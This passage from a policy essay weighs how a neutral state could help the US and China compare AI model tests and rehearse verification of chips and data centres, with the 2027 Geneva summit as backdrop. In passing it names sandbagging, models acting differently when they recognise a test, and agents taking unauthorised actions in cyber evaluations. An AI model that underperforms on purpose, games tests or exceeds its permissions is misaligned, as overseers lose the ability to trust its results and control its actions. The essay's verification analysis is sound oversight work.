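To judge whether a comparison is fair, the laboratory needs to know the tasks, the tools each model had, the number of attempts and whether each attempt succeeded. It should not see either model's weights or training data, or successful answers that are dangerous in themselves, such as working attack software or instructions for making a pathogen. Singer adds that neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that could increase the danger, in fields such as biology.

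Hacking tests suit these limits best. The organisers can hide a secret code on a practice computer, and a model that returns the code has shown that it broke in. The laboratory then checks the code without seeing the attack. Biology tests have no equally simple proof of success, so they should come later.

A government could seal a misleading result by testing a weaker model than its best or by training the model to fail. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open problems in evaluating models. Dong warns that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody has instructed it to cheat. The laboratory therefore cannot certify that either model is safe, and should certify only that both sides sealed their results before the comparison.

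Both governments would also worry about what their scores revealed. A low score might show that a country's developers were behind, and a high score might show that they had built something dangerous. The governments are more likely to take part if the laboratory reports only to them and publishes nothing. A company might still refuse to supply its model, and the laboratory could then compare only models that anyone can download.

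### Rehearsing the verification of chips and data centres

The United States and China have no agreement on AI that requires inspections of data centres. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect compliance with rules on AI in weapons to remain much harder to verify.

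In one scheme the report describes, companies would install special verification equipment in their data centres, and both governments would inspect a separate data centre and agree to trust it. This second data centre would run checks on sensitive material without exposing it. The report discusses neutral territory as one possible location, which is the most direct published suggestion of a role for a country like Switzerland.

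Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that inspectors might check:

- the chips are only running finished models, not training new ones;
- the model on the chips is one that has passed agreed tests;
- a training run is using the agreed code and data.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with a stake in the field, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices copy the network traffic, and the system then repeats some of the recorded work to see whether the results match. Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the jobs. If 1% of the recorded jobs were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the record is complete and that inspectors would recognise every false job they repeat. A rehearsal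 could test both assumptions.

Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. A neutral site could add attackers from the US and China, with each country's engineers trying to cheat equipment the other trusts.

The host would need a few racks of chips, far less than a supercomputer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres apart from other computing, because inspectors cannot learn much from a building's power use if other machines there also use a lot of power. It also recommends keeping them away from military sites, where inspections could expose unrelated secrets. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer also runs weather forecasts, so it would fail the first condition, and a separate civilian building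 would be better.

Obtaining the chips could be harder than finding the building. Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese engineers take apart advanced American hardware, and Beijing might be just as reluctant to let American engineers take apart Huawei's. Older chips that both countries already own would be enough for a first rehearsal.

Fear of spying could stop the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would eventually carry out trial inspections of data centres. It expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more ambitious and would include both powers, but it would still give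 each one monitoring data and inspection results so that it could verify compliance itself. A third state should therefore offer to host and test equipment, and leave each power to decide whether the other has complied.

### How AI differs from nuclear testing

Supporters of AI verification often point to arms control. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. The comparison is sound in some respects, because governments can study methods before they agree on limits, as the seismic experts' group did, and can design inspection equipment together, as Norway and Britain did.

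But training an AI model doesn't produce seismic waves that other countries can detect, as an underground explosion does. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would give inspectors far more places to watch.

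A model is also a set of files that someone can copy. Inspectors can follow a warhead through a building, but if they watch someone delete a model, they cannot know whether another copy exists.

Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI models. A promise from Washington or Beijing may therefore depend on what a company is willing or legally obliged to disclose. AI also changes quickly. The seismic experts could take years over their methods because earthquakes do not change, but a set of hacking tasks can become useless as a test within months if new models complete them all. Dong concludes that AI verification has to be continuous, because a developer may soon update a certified model.

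These differences favour small, repeatable projects over a permanent inspectorate. They also make early results less valuable, because a laboratory that stops writing new tests will quickly have nothing useful to offer.

### Switzerland, Norway or Singapore

*The Diplomat* names Norway and Singapore as countries that could follow Switzerland's example and broker contact between Washington and Beijing. They have different strengths.

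| | Switzerland | Norway | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to both powers | Both have sent officials to Geneva since 2024 | American ally; normal relations with China since 2016 | Works closely with both; hosts a yearly defence conference that both attend |
| Technical staff | Strong AI research at two federal universities; national supercomputer | Long experience of seismic monitoring and rehearsing inspections | National AI safety institute |
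| Dependence | American chips; cloud services from both powers | American military protection; large state investments in American technology companies | Trade with both powers; American chips and security ties |
| Best suited to | Venue and reserve route | Rehearsing inspections | Definitions and test comparison |

Switzerland has the clearest advantage in tasks that involve embassies, secure buildings and discretion, but it is less ready to run a technical service. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, April 2026) summarised a consultation on the country's role in AI. Participants praised Swiss research institutions, but some noted that the country had no production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. A laboratory that handled sealed results would need something similar. The consultation was not a representative survey, and most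 of its contributors had an interest in a larger Swiss role.

Dependence on imports makes this problem worse, because a Swiss laboratory could lose access to an American model in the middle of a comparison. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme of a conference near Lausanne, cites American export controls on frontier models as a shock that made Swiss reliance on foreign AI "concrete and urgent".

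Norway knows more than the other two about how inspections go wrong. Its weakness is access, because it is a NATO member and Beijing has frozen relations with it before. China might accept Norwegian advice on how to run a rehearsal but would probably want the rehearsal held elsewhere.

Singapore may be the best choice for comparing tests. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to discuss priorities for AI safety research. Singapore also chaired the second United Nations group on cyber security, which is useful experience for drafting alert rules. Dong says scientists from Singapore and other places should work with Chinese and American scientists on verifiable safety. But Singapore depends heavily on trade with both powers, so either could put pressure on it.

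Singapore could draft the thresholds and organise the tests, while Norway trains the people who rehearse inspections and Switzerland provides the building and the reserve route. But more participants would create more chances for leaks, so a single state should start with just one of these tasks.

### The Geneva summit of June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), it will take place at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI to increase prosperity for everyone and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025,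 to shape the programme and recruit senior participants.

In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about six million francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. The United States and China may still each scrutinize the sponsor list if it includes the other's AI companies.

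The Swiss government does not want the summit to produce extensive global rules. Albert Rösti, whose department is leading the preparations, said in July 2026 that he welcomed international AI governance as long as it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In parliament, the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues filed a motion asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from very capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the government opposed the motion, although it shared some of the underlying concern. The consultation by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace likewise favoured practical tools and advised against "a universal treaty process".

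Switzerland's preference for minimal rules should make the country more acceptable to Washington. Parts of the Swiss agenda may also appeal to Beijing, since Rösti wants developing countries to take part in AI. However, Rösti announced the summit dates in a speech on behalf of about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he called for AI to be firmly rooted in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance. China does not belong to the coalition and could take the warning as criticism.

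China also has its own forum. In July 2026 it launched an AI organisation with 29 founding signatories, a headquarters in Shanghai and no major Western democracy among its members, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Beijing therefore does not need a summit in Geneva to show leadership on AI.

The summit is useful for US-China talks mainly because it gives officials and company engineers an ordinary reason to be in Geneva. A two-day public event is a poor setting for confidential work on alerts or tests, but they could meet in another building, before or after the summit, without having to explain the journey. Switzerland should keep that meeting out of the summit's programme and accept that it may get no public credit. A host that needs a success to announce in June will be tempted to push the two sides to move faster than they want.

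### The case for leaving it to the two powers

There are good reasons not to involve a neutral state. The United States and China reached their understandings of 2026 without visible outside help, and the United States and the Soviet Union arranged the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 between themselves. Singer also proposes direct talks on testing. Every additional participant can leak, needs security clearance and takes time to reply, and even a few minutes' delay could matter in an AI incident.

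Small states also lack expertise in the most advanced systems. The companies that build them know the most, and the main government testers work in large countries. Dong cites recent testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that agents using American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber evaluations. A Swiss or Norwegian laboratory would need years to build comparable experience and might never get access to the same models.

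These objections are convincing for the venue and the main incident channel, which the two powers can manage themselves. They are weaker for definitions, because the two governments may not notice that they are using a phrase differently. They also do not address distrust over tests. If neither side believes the other's results, more direct talks will not produce a result that both believe.

Lack of expertise is the hardest objection to answer. A third state can hire good engineers and borrow specialists from universities, but it cannot make a company hand over its best model. It should therefore begin with models that anyone can download and not promise to judge secret ones. It should also offer help only where both governments have said they want it, because an unwanted project could distract officials from the direct talks.

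### A first year

A state that wanted to try could follow this sequence in 2027, with a decision after each step about whether to continue:

1. **January and February.** Ask each government privately which tasks it would accept, which it would refuse and whom it would send. Announce nothing.
2. **March to May.** Give both the list of twenty invented incidents, collect their answers separately and draft a threshold for the cases on which they agree.
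3. **April to June.** Ask one laboratory in each country to run the same hacking test on the same downloadable model, and look for differences in method.
4. **June.** Bring the experts together for two days around the Geneva summit, in a separate building, to discuss the draft and the test results.
5. **July to September.** If the direct incident channel has staff and rules by then, begin drills on the reserve route.
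6. **September to November.** Try the sealed comparison with 200 tasks. Treat it as a test of the procedure, and write the other 700 only if both sides want a real answer.
7. **December.** Decide with both governments whether to plan a small rehearsal of data centre verification.

This programme would need perhaps a dozen specialists, who would spend part of their time on translation and security. The verification rehearsal would cost more, which is one reason to do it last.

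The state should not start if either government refuses at the first step or agrees only because it hopes to discuss something else, such as chip sales. Later, it should stop if one power demands information about the other or insists on excluding the other's citizens from a shared laboratory. Two cancelled meetings with no new date would be a strong sign that interest has gone, as would a government's refusal to name anyone who could act on the results.

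If there is a leak, the work should pause until both sides are satisfied that they know how it happened. When the two governments begin to handle a task directly, the neutral state should withdraw from it and give both of them its drafts, test records and drill logs so that they do not have to start again.
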